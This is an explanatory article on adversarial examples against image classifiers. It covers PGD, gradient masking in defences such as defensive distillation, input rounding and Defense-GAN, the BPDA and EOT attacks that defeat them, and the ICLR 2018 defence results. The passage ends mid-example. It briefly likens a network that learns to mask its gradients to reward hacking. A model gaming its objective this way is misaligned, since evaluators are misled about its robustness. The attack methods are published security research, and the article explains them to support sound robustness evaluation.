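# Gradient obfuscation in defended classifiers and what stronger optimisation attacks reveal

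## Adversarial examples and what an attack can prove

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within stated limits, so that a classifier, such as an image recogniser or a spam filter, gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after they found that they could alter an image network's answer at will with changes almost too small to see. Many researchers have since proposed defences, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that few survive an attacker who takes the defence into account.

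The usual search for adversarial examples follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the classifier's error fastest. In gradient masking, a defence spoils the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. The search then finds nothing, and the classifier wrongly appears robust.

### Scores, probabilities and loss

A neural network with K classes turns an input x into K raw scores, called logits, and its answer is the class with the highest score. The softmax function converts the scores z₁, …, z_K into positive numbers that add up to one:

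pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

People usually treat pᵢ as the probability that the network assigns to class i. Cross-entropy loss is then −log p_y, where y is the true class. The loss is close to zero when p_y is close to 1, and it grows without limit as p_y approaches zero. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce this loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to increase it.

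Cross-entropy is only a proxy for the attacker's goal, which is misclassification. Suppose one network gives the true class a probability of 0.4 and three other classes 0.2 each, while a second network gives the true class 0.45 and one other class 0.55. The first network has the higher loss, yet only the second misclassifies the input. The margin loss, defined as the highest wrong-class score minus the true-class score, avoids this problem because it is positive exactly when the attack has succeeded.

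### How large a change counts as small

Let δ = x′ − x denote the change. The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates, the ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest absolute change to any one coordinate. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, acknowledge that no such distance matches human perception perfectly. Researchers use them anyway because they are easy to compute and specify exactly what the attacker may do.

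The perturbation budget ε is the largest change an attack may make. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, common ℓ∞ budgets are 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. A budget of 8/255 lets an attack change every colour value in the picture at once, each by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert wrote in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) that they knew of no published reason for these numbers. The assumption behind any such budget is that a change this small cannot alter what the picture shows.

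Real attackers do not have to stay within an ℓp budget. Carlini and colleagues concede this but defend the budgets by arguing that a classifier that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. The reverse does not hold, because a classifier can resist every small pixel change and still misclassify a rotated image.

### Two ways to pose the search

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, set out the two standard problems side by side. A fixed-budget attack looks for the highest loss within the budget:

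maximise L(f(x′), y) over x′, subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε and x′ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here f is the classifier, L the loss, d the chosen distance and n the number of input values. The last condition keeps x′ a valid image. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label:

minimise d(x, x′) over x′, subject to maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ(x′) ≥ z_y(x′) and x′ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The smallest distance that satisfies these conditions is the robustness radius of x. It is zero if the classifier already misclassifies x (*Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1*, 2019).

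Minimum-norm search is the older form of attack. Szegedy and colleagues formulated it using ℓ2 distance and a chosen wrong label. Solving the problem exactly was too hard, so they used an approximation that adds the loss to the distance as a penalty.

Exact solutions to both problems would agree, since a fixed-budget attack would succeed once the budget passed the radius. The radius is more informative because it determines whether an attack can succeed at any budget. Evaluators more often report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly after an attack within one budget, and the choice of budget can decide which classifier looks better. Risse and colleagues attacked several CIFAR-10 networks at different ℓ∞ budgets. At 1/255, a network trained on adversarial examples misclassified 38% of images, compared with 43% for a network trained by a different robust method.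 At 8/255, the error rates were 92% and 73% respectively, so the second network did better.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard fixed-budget attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write its update for the ℓ∞ distance essentially as follows:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) )

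Each entry of the gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss rises as one input value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down. Under an ℓ∞ limit, this raises the loss most for a small step, because moving one coordinate does not reduce how far the others can move. The step size α sets how far each value moves. The projection Π returns the point to the allowed region by clipping each value to within ε of the original and then to the range from 0 to 1.

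The attacker starts at x or at a random allowed point and repeats the update a fixed number of times. For ℓ2, each step follows the direction of the gradient itself, and the projection returns the point to a ball around x. The method is called descent even though it increases the loss, because it is gradient descent on the negative of the loss.

### A classifier with two inputs

A case small enough to solve by hand makes all this concrete. Take a classifier with inputs a and b and the score

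s(x) = 3a + 4b − 2.5

The label changes at s = 0. At the point (0.5, 0.5), the score s is 1.5 + 2 − 2.5 = 1. Suppose the positive label is correct. If we treat s as the true-class logit minus the other logit, the margin loss is −s and softmax gives the true class a probability of about 0.73.

The distance an attacker must move to reach the boundary depends on the norm. With an ℓ1 budget, the best attack changes only b, which has the larger weight, so the score falls by 4 per unit of change. With an ℓ2 budget, the shortest path is perpendicular to the boundary, and the score falls by √(3² + 4²) = 5 per unit. The same rule holds for any linear score, and *DeepFool* (2015) states it for any number of classes. With an ℓ∞ budget, both inputs can move the full distance, so the score falls by 3 + 4 = 7 per unit. Dividing the starting score of 1 by these rates gives true radii of 1/4, 1/5 and 1/7.

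| Distance | Fall in score per unit | Robustness radius | Nearest point with s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 4 | 0.25 | (0.5, 0.25) |
| ℓ2 | 5 | 0.20 | (0.38, 0.34) |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | about 0.143 | about (0.357, 0.357) |

At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.10, the score can fall by at most 0.7, to 0.3 at the point (0.4, 0.4). No permitted change alters the label, so the original point is robust at that budget. At a budget of 0.15, the score can fall by up to 1.05, to −0.05 at (0.35, 0.35), which the classifier gets wrong.

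PGD finds that point easily. Raising either input raises the true-class score, so PGD increases the loss by lowering both. With ε = 0.15 and α = 0.05, a run from (0.5, 0.5) gives scores of 0.65, 0.30 and −0.05 after the first three steps. A fourth step would land on (0.30, 0.30), outside the budget, and the projection would return it to (0.35, 0.35).

Real networks are nonlinear, but simpler linear models are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) lists shallow softmax models among those fooled.

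### What success proves, and what failure proves

If someone runs the same attack on the same classifier at a budget of 0.15 but stops after two steps, the score is still 0.30 and the label has not changed, so the attack fails. An attacker might instead draw points at random from the allowed square. Only a sliver in one corner, about one part in 860 of the area, has the wrong label, so a hundred draws would all miss it roughly nine times in ten.

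Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) explain in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one attack to work, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" for the same reason. A single adversarial example proves that the classifier is weak at that input, and anyone can check this by running the classifier on the example. A failed attack proves only that one search, with its particular settings, did not find an adversarial example.

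Robust accuracy and radii measured by attack are therefore upper bounds on the true values, and how tight they are depends on how well the attack searches. If an attack on 1,000 test images leaves 600 correctly classified, but adversarial examples within the budget also exist for 150 of those 600, the evaluator reports a robust accuracy of 60% when the true figure is 45%. A better attack can lower the reported figure, but not below 45%. Similarly, in the two-input example, a minimum-norm search that ends at (0.30, 0.30) has found an adversarial example at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.20. This shows that the radius is at most 0.20, while the true value is 0.143.

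Defensive distillation trains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier copy. This defence cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then built new attacks that found adversarial examples for every image they tried on the distilled networks.

Random noise makes an even weaker test. Szegedy and colleagues trained two small sigmoid networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in either network, whereas adversarial changes with an average size of about 0.06 fooled both on every image. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of detecting a failure in a system that fails one time in a billion.

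A failed attack is evidence of robustness to the extent that the search would probably have found an adversarial example if one existed. Mądry and colleagues tried to show that PGD meets this standard. For each of five test images, they restarted it from 100,000 random points on both normally and adversarially trained networks, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD, though they allowed that isolated higher maxima might exist. Their results are good evidence about the kinds of networks they tested, but much weaker evidence about a new defence, whose gradients may not guide the search towards adversarial examples.

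### Certified bounds and adversarial training

A certified method gives a lower bound on the true radius by proving that no change up to some size can alter the label. For a linear classifier with two classes, *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) proves that the prediction cannot change at an ℓ∞ budget ε if the margin exceeds ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In the two-input example, the condition is 1 > 7ε, which gives exactly the radius of 1/7 found above. For deep networks, a certified radius is usually smaller than the true one, and Carlini and colleagues noted that exact verification is often computationally infeasible even for networks of modest size. A certificate also covers only the inputs it was computed for and the stated kind of change. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, adds that natural shifts in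 the data may not match the threat model that a robustness guarantee assumes.

Adversarial training tries to make the classifier more robust in the first place. Mądry and colleagues choose the weights θ to minimise the average, over the training data, of the highest loss that an attacker can cause within the budget:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over permitted δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

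In practice, defenders who use adversarial training run PGD on the training inputs and update the weights on the results. If PGD always found the allowed perturbation with the highest loss, a low training loss would guarantee robustness on the training inputs. PGD may not find it, so the trained network still has to be tested with attacks. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing only with the attack used in training, because the network may have overfitted to it.

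### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and gradients and how any defence works. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on one model and tries them on another.

Adversarial examples transfer because different networks share many of their mistakes, though the overlap varies widely. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples for each of six MNIST classifiers and tested them on the other five. Error rates ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair.

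Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box evaluation, following the old security principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a classifier that resists every white-box attack also resists every black-box attack. But an evaluator runs only some of the possible white-box attacks. If those attacks rely on a gradient that the defence has obfuscated, they can all fail even when a black-box transfer attack, which does not use that gradient, would fool the classifier.

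## How defences lose useful gradients, and how each failure is repaired

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced the term "gradient masking" in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) for defences that produce "a model that does not have useful gradients". Their example was replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example. Its output label changes abruptly as the input changes, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. The classifier still has adversarial examples, and attackers had already found some by attacking a smoothed version of it and transferring the results.

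Papernot and colleagues then showed that a network with ordinary gradients can have the same weakness. Their attacker cannot see inside the target, so they send it inputs, train a substitute network on the labels it returns, and compute adversarial examples on the substitute. One target was a network adversarially trained against changes of 0.15 per pixel. With changes of 0.4, a one-step gradient attack computed on the target itself succeeded 43% of the time, while the same attack computed on the substitute succeeded 71% of the time. An attacker with full access could also have built the substitute, so the lower figure reflects a poor gradient. When the researchers trained the target against changes of 0.3, the direct attack succeeded 30% of the time and the substitute attack 10%.

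In that case the network learned to mask its gradients. Athalye and colleagues use the narrower term obfuscated gradients for defences whose design makes masking unavoidable, whether intended or not. They distinguish gradients that are missing or wrong, random, or vanishing or exploding. They count numerical problems among the missing gradients, but numerical problems are easier to repair and understand, so they come first here.

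Software computes a gradient by the chain rule, multiplying one factor for each stage of the calculation. Suppose a defence transforms the input with a function g and then computes a score s, and the attacker's loss is L(s). The gradient is

∇ₓL = L′(s) · g′(x)ᵀ ∇s(g(x))

Here L′(s) is the slope of the loss with respect to the score, ∇s is the gradient of the score, and g′(x) holds the derivatives of the transformation. One bad factor is enough to make the product useless, and the right repair depends on which factor is bad.

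### Numerical saturation

Papernot, McDaniel and other colleagues had proposed defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). The method adds a temperature T to the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T))

A high temperature makes the probabilities more equal. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records the probabilities it gives for every training image. The defender then trains a second network with the same architecture to match those probabilities at the same temperature, and sets the temperature back to 1 before using it.

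Because training divides the logits by 100, the second network learns logits about 100 times larger. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports that on MNIST the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. When T is set back to 1, softmax turns logits this large into probabilities that a computer can barely distinguish from 1 and 0, and small changes to the input no longer change them.

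Papernot and colleagues measured gradients on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 images in the ordinary network and for 7,908 in the network distilled at T = 100. They took this as a sign that the classifier had become smoother and that fooling it would take larger changes to the input. The success rate of their attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. They also reported that fooling the MNIST network now meant changing 14.08% of the input values on average, up from 1.55%. But they measured this with the same attack, so 14.08% is only an upper bound on the average change needed.

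The two-input classifier from the previous section shows why small gradients don't imply robustness. Its score is s(x) = 3a + 4b − 2.5, which equals 1 at the point (0.5, 0.5). Multiplying the score by 1,000 doesn't change its sign, so every label stays the same and the ℓ∞ robustness radius at that point is still 1/7, or about 0.143.

The gradient that PGD follows vanishes when the score s is large. For two classes, cross-entropy loss is log(1 + exp(−s)), and its slope is −1/(1 + exp(s)). The slope is about −0.27 at a score of 1 and about −10⁻⁴³⁴ at a score of 1,000. The smallest positive number in standard double precision is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, so the computer rounds the second slope to zero. PGD steps according to the sign of the gradient, which is now zero, so it never leaves the starting point.

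ℓ∞ PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it would take a full step even if the gradient were 10⁻³⁰. It fails here because the gradient is exactly zero. In single precision, which most neural networks use, the slope underflows to zero once the scaled score passes about 100. Random restarts hardly help, because at a budget of 0.15 only about 1% of the allowed square has a score below that.

The margin loss, −1,000(3a + 4b − 2.5), repairs this because its gradient is (−3,000, −4,000) everywhere. PGD lowers both inputs as it did for the original classifier, and three steps of 0.05 bring them to (0.35, 0.35), where the scaled score is −50 and the label is wrong. Changing the loss was enough because the only faulty factor in the chain rule was L′(s), which had rounded to zero. Dividing the score by 1,000 before computing cross-entropy works just as well.

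Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation by modifying an attack from Papernot and colleagues that changes a few pixels by a large amount. The original attack takes its gradients from the logits, which avoids underflow in the softmax. But it gives equal weight to all changes in the logits, including changes to logits too low to affect the label, and distillation enlarges these irrelevant changes along with the rest. Carlini and Wagner switched to gradients of the softmax probabilities, divided the logits by the distillation temperature T so that these gradients did not vanish, and simplified the rule for choosing pixels.

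On the distilled MNIST network, where the original attack had almost always failed, the modified attack made the network assign a chosen wrong label to 96.4% of images, changing about 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time and changed about 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner note that this comparison is not entirely fair, since they had adapted the attack to distilled networks. Even so, the results don't suggest that distillation made the network harder to fool. Their later, stronger attacks included a version of the margin loss computed on the logits.

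### Shattered gradients

Athalye and colleagues call a gradient shattered when it does not exist or is incorrect. A defence can cause this by rounding its input. Suppose the two-input classifier rounds a and b to one decimal place before computing the score. The point (0.5, 0.5) still scores 1. Moving both inputs down to 0.4 lowers the score only to 0.3, but an input that rounds to (0.4, 0.3) scores −0.1. To round to those values, b has to fall just below 0.35 and a below 0.45. The ℓ∞ radius is therefore 0.15, only slightly larger than the original classifier's 0.143.

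The score is flat between jumps, so its gradient is zero there and undefined at the jumps. Switching to the margin loss doesn't help, because the zero is now in g′(x), the derivative of the rounding, which multiplies the gradient of any loss. An attacker who wants to keep using gradients has to replace g′(x).

| Version of the classifier | ℓ∞ radius | Cross-entropy gradient at (0.5, 0.5) | Margin-loss gradient at (0.5, 0.5) | Repair |
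|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | about 0.143 | (−0.81, −1.08) | (−3, −4) | None needed |
| Score multiplied by 1,000 | about 0.143 | (0, 0) after underflow | (−3,000, −4,000) | Margin loss, or divide the score |
| Inputs rounded to one decimal | 0.15 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Substitute gradient |

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, supplies the missing factor. Many defences put a preprocessing step g in front of an ordinary classifier f, and the step returns something close to its input, so g(x) ≈ x. The derivative of g should then be close to the derivative of the identity function, which is 1. BPDA runs the real g forwards and pretends on the way back that it was the identity:

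∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂  ≈  ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

In the rounded example, the substitute gradient of the margin loss is (−3, −4) at every point. With a budget of 0.16 and steps of 0.04, PGD moves both inputs from 0.50 through 0.46, 0.42 and 0.38 to 0.34. The real classifier's scores at these five points are 1, 1, 0.3, 0.3 and −0.4. Two of the four steps leave the score unchanged, and an attacker who judged each step by its immediate effect might have stopped after the first. The substitute gradient still points towards the boundary where the real score is flat.

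In its general form, BPDA replaces any layer that has no useful derivative with a similar differentiable function, again only on the backward pass. Using the substitute on both passes would mean attacking a different classifier. Athalye and colleagues tried this and found it completely ineffective against one defence and many times less effective against another. BPDA's gradients are only approximate, so it often needs more iterations than ordinary PGD. It can also fail because the attacker chose a poor substitute, so a failed attack is weak evidence that the defence is robust.

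Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, described a rounding defence much like the one above. His target was CLEVER, a method that estimates a lower bound on the robustness radius from gradients at randomly sampled points. He passed the input through a staircase function:

h(x) = ceil(cx) / c

The function ceil rounds up to a whole number, and c sets the number of steps. With c = 255, the staircase function only rounds each input value to 8-bit precision and otherwise leaves the classifier unchanged. But every sampled gradient is zero with probability one, so the CLEVER score would be high even for a fragile classifier.

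CLEVER formally applies only to functions with a limit on their steepness, which a staircase does not have. To meet this requirement, Goodfellow replaced each jump with a narrow, steep ramp, which makes the function continuous. If the ramps take up a fifth of each step, the derivative is still zero at four out of five random input values, and narrower ramps can raise that share as close to 100% as desired. The gradient is therefore still useless to anyone who samples it, and to a gradient attack. An attacker can use BPDA to replace this kind of function too.

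A computable gradient can also point the wrong way. One detector of adversarial examples that Athalye and colleagues studied compares an input's distances to its nearest neighbours in a batch of clean images. These distances are differentiable, but their gradient reflects only the current neighbours. As the input moves, other images become the nearest, and the original direction no longer helps the attack. The method's designers had attacked it by adding a detection penalty to the loss, but the attack failed on every image.

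Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector instead of repairing that gradient, and attacked the classifier until it gave the wrong label with high confidence. With an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 0.015, the attack reduced accuracy to 2%. The detector passed 97% of the altered images as clean, compared with 98% of unaltered ones.

### Random gradients

Some defences make a new random choice for each classification, such as how much to resize the image or which parts of the network to switch off. PGD computes its gradient for one random choice, but the next classification uses another, so a step that would have fooled the classifier under the first choice may have no effect under the second.

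Expectation over transformation (EOT) directs the attack at the average. If t is a random transformation drawn from a distribution T, the attacker maximises the expected loss, whose gradient is the expected gradient:

∇ₓ E[L(f(t(x)), y)] = E[∇ₓ L(f(t(x)), y)] ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f(tᵢ(x)), y)

The sum runs over k independent draws t₁, …, t_k. The attacker needs to know their distribution but not the defence's next draw.

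The attack needs more draws when the noise is larger. In the two-input example, suppose a random defence adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the margin-loss gradient for a, which is −3. A single draw has the wrong sign about 38% of the time. Averaging ten draws cuts this to about 17%, and averaging a hundred cuts it to about 0.1%, because the standard deviation of the average is the original divided by the square root of the number of draws. A noisier defence therefore slows the attack but doesn't remove the adversarial examples.

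Stochastic activation pruning defends a network by randomly setting some of its internal values to zero and scaling up the rest. The original evaluation used a single gradient step, which is a weak test when the gradient depends on one random draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step and fixed a division by numbers close to zero that made the gradients explode. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

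Randomness also makes it harder to say when an attack has succeeded, because the defence may label the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Athalye and colleagues therefore also applied a stricter rule that counted an attack only if the classifier was wrong on all ten runs. Even then, stochastic activation pruning kept less than 10% accuracy at the larger budget.

Another defence resized each ImageNet photograph at random and padded it with zeros at random positions. Its designers had tested an attack optimised over a small fixed set of these patterns, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to 32.8%. They considered an attack over a larger set computationally impossible and doubted that it would converge. Athalye and colleagues found that the original attack had overfitted to its fixed set. When they drew new patterns throughout the search, they made the classifier assign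 every image a chosen wrong label in all ten runs.

Some defences are both random and non-differentiable. Image quilting, for example, rebuilds a picture from patches of clean pictures. The attacker can combine the repairs, using BPDA to get a derivative for each random draw and EOT to average over the draws.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

A defence can also lose useful gradients by running a long calculation on the input before classifying it. PixelDefend uses a generative model, which has learned what typical images look like, to search for a more probable image close to the input, and then classifies that image. Defense-GAN uses a generator, a network G that turns a short list of numbers z into an image. It runs many steps of gradient descent to find the z whose image G(z) best matches the input, and then classifies G(z).

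Differentiating through such a search means treating it as one very deep network and multiplying the derivatives of all its steps. Over 200 steps, a gradient that shrinks by 10% at each step falls to less than a billionth of its original size, while one that grows by 10% at each step becomes almost 200 million times larger. The PixelDefend paper gave vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required as reasons for not attacking the whole defence.

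BPDA avoids the long product by treating the whole search as the identity on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues used it to reduce PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a claimed 46% to 9%.

Reparameterisation goes around the search in a different way. The attacker writes the input as x = h(z), choosing a differentiable function h whose outputs the defence leaves alone:

g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

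The defended classifier f(g(h(z))) then equals f(h(z)), and the attacker can follow the gradient with respect to z without differentiating through g. For Defense-GAN, the natural choice of h is the generator itself. Athalye and colleagues searched for pictures that were close to the original, came from the generator and fooled the classifier:

minimise ‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z)) over z

The first term keeps the picture close to the original, the second rewards misclassification, and c balances the two. This search succeeded on every MNIST image tested. The average ℓ2 distance, normalised by image size, was 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for an undefended classifier. So restricting an attacker to pictures the generator can produce made the attack only slightly harder.

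The success was theoretical, though, because the condition g(h(z)) = h(z) holds only if Defense-GAN always finds the best z. In practice, even when the generator can produce a picture exactly, the search often returns a slightly different one, and the adversarial change is lost. Against the defence as actually built, Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead and succeeded only 45% of the time. The earlier adversarial examples would fool an ideal Defense-GAN, but some of the real one's resistance comes from errors in its search.

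Defences that clean up the input with a generative model still run into this problem. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review by an independent researcher, cites 2025 work in which the robustness of one such family collapsed once attackers correctly computed its gradients and sampled its randomness.

### Masking learned in training

The failures so far come from something a designer added, but a network can also learn to mask its gradients when it trains against a weak attack. PGD is slow to run during training, so early adversarial training on large datasets used single-step attacks. The simplest, the fast gradient sign method, takes one PGD step of the full size ε from the original input. It finds the worst change within the budget only if the loss is nearly linear along that step.

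*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) points out that a flexible network can reach a low training loss in two ways. It can become robust, so that no permitted change causes a high loss, or its loss can curve sharply around the training points, so that the single step goes in a poor direction and produces a harmless change. Training rewards both equally. The paper likens the second to reward hacking, in which a system meets its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

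A small change to the two-input classifier produces this kind of failure. Let the score be

s(x) = 3a + 4b − 2.5 − 0.02 · sin(500(a + b − 1))

The extra term never changes the score by more than 0.02, so the ℓ∞ radius stays between 0.140 and 0.146. But it adds −10 to both partial derivatives at (0.5, 0.5), changing them from 3 and 4 to −7 and −6. An attacker who follows this gradient to lower the score raises both inputs. At a budget of 0.15, the single step ends at (0.65, 0.65) with a score of about 2.06, so the attack makes the classifier more confident in the right answer. PGD with steps of 0.05 ends at the same point.

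A small random move before the first step will often fix this failure, because both derivatives have the right sign at about 60% of nearby points. A new loss or more arithmetic precision would not help, since the gradient is exact.

Tramèr and colleagues observed the same pattern in a large ImageNet classifier after single-step adversarial training. Its average gradient was larger than an ordinary network's (0.17 compared with 0.10), so it had not vanished, but it no longer pointed towards the worst changes to the input. The cosine similarity between the single-step and multi-step perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

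With an ℓ∞ budget of 16/256, the trained classifier misclassified 26.6% of images when the researchers computed the single step on its own gradient, and 36.3% when they computed the step on a different, undefended network and transferred the result. They also built a single-step attack that begins with a small random move, and it did better than the plain version against both defended and undefended networks.

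Masking of this kind can appear partway through training. According to *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020), one-step and PGD attacks cause similar losses early in single-step training, but by the end PGD causes a much higher loss at a budget of 8/255. The gap stays small throughout when the network trains against PGD. To stop a network from weakening its own training attack, Tramèr and colleagues also trained it on adversarial examples computed on other, fixed networks, whose gradients it cannot influence.

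Training against a multi-step attack does not always prevent masking either. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, examined a popular variant of adversarial training called TRADES. It minimises the average of

CE(f(x), y) + β · [ maximum over permitted δ of KL(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

CE is the cross-entropy on the original image, and KL measures how much the network's probabilities for the altered image differ from those for the original. The coefficient β weights the KL term.

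Li and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, using the same settings but different random seeds. One normal run had 24.4% robust accuracy under ten steps of PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. Another run scored higher under PGD, at 28.7%, but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. Choosing between the two by PGD score would therefore select the network with about half the robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

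Masking depended heavily on the training settings. Li and colleagues classed a run as masked if its accuracy was at least 8 percentage points higher under PGD than under the gradient-free attack. With β = 3, a learning rate of 0.1 and 256 images per training batch, 7 of 10 runs were masked. With 512 images per batch, none were. With β = 1, all runs were masked at every batch size tried. With β = 6, only 1 run in 10 was masked at the smallest batch size and none were at the larger ones. These results are a reason to check any TRADES network with a gradient-free attack, but they do not show that TRADES usually fails.

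Li and colleagues suggest that the network overfits to the attack used in training. That attack pushes the probabilities for the original and altered images apart, while the weight updates pull them back together. The updates can do this by making the attack ineffective. In the run the team studied most closely, the network was at times more accurate on attacked training images than on clean ones, which should not happen if the attack is working. Some runs later recovered without intervention. To fix the problem during training, the team proposes monitoring a first-order estimate of how much the attack could still raise the loss, and adding random noise to the inputs when the estimate gets too large.

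### The defences at ICLR 2018

To find out how common obfuscation was among published defences, Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. They chose defences that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, and also included the nearest-neighbour detection method, which had not been proposed as a defence. They tested each one under the threat model in its own paper.

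Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six completely and one, Defense-GAN, partially. The table includes only results for which Athalye and colleagues report both the designers' figure and their own. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 is 8/256.

| Defence | Dataset | Budget | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy after the new attack | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 80% | 30% | BPDA |
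| Thermometer encoding alone | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 50% | 0% | BPDA |
| Strongest input transformations | ImageNet | normalised ℓ2, 0.01 | over 60% | 0% | BPDA and EOT |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% | EOT |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 46% | 9% | BPDA |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.015 | 16% | 15% | None needed |

Thermometer encoding had the highest claimed robustness. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones followed by zeros, like the mercury in a thermometer. With ten levels, entry k is 1 if the value exceeds k/10, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wanted to break the nearly linear behaviour that many researchers blame for adversarial examples. But the code changes only when a value crosses a level, so the encoding also removes the gradient.

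The designers knew that ordinary PGD would not work on thermometer encoding, so they wrote a special attack for it. Against this attack, a network with thermometer encoding alone kept 50% accuracy. Adding seven steps of the same attack to training raised accuracy to 80%. But in their own tests, adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network cut it to 67%, so an attacker without access to the gradient did better than one with it. Athalye and colleagues list this among the symptoms of gradient masking.

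For their BPDA attack, they replaced the encoding on the backward pass with

τ̂ₖ(x) = min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1)

here written for ten levels. For a value of 0.66, the first six entries become 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.06, and the rest are zero. Each of the six now rises and falls with x, so the network's gradient can flow back to the pixel. The substitute is crude. It gives no slope to the seventh entry, for instance, even though raising the pixel above 0.7 would switch that entry on.

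Under the stronger attack, accuracy with encoding alone fell to 1% at half the original budget and to 0% at the full budget, no better than an undefended network. With adversarial training added, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50% at the same budget, so the encoding contributed nothing to the remaining 30%. The combination did worse because the network had trained only on adversarial examples from the designers' weaker attack.

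Both defences whose claims held were forms of adversarial training. One was the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues found no sign of obfuscated gradients in it, and noted that its designers had already tested for all the symptoms on their list. But they cautioned that other researchers had found adversarial training difficult on datasets as large as ImageNet, and that training against ℓ∞ changes gives only limited protection against changes measured in other ways.

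The other was cascade adversarial training, which computes adversarial examples on one network with a multi-step attack and uses them, together with single-step examples, to train a second network. Its designers tested it with a strong optimisation attack and reported only 16% accuracy at a budget of 0.015. Athalye and colleagues could not significantly lower that figure, so the claim held up. The defence was still weak, since PGD training keeps over 70% accuracy at the same budget.

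## Attacks within a fixed perturbation budget

PGD can fail to find adversarial examples even when its gradients are accurate. Besides the budget, the attacker has to choose a step size, a number of steps, a starting point and a loss, and a bad choice of any of these can make the attack fail.

### How PGD misses with a correct gradient

Consider a classifier with a single input x and the score

s(x) = 10 · |x − 0.43| − 0.1

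The score is negative, and the label wrong, only for inputs between 0.42 and 0.44. An attacker starts at 0.5, where the score is 0.6, and can change the input by at most 0.10. The adversarial examples are therefore within the budget, and descending the gradient from any other allowed point leads towards them.

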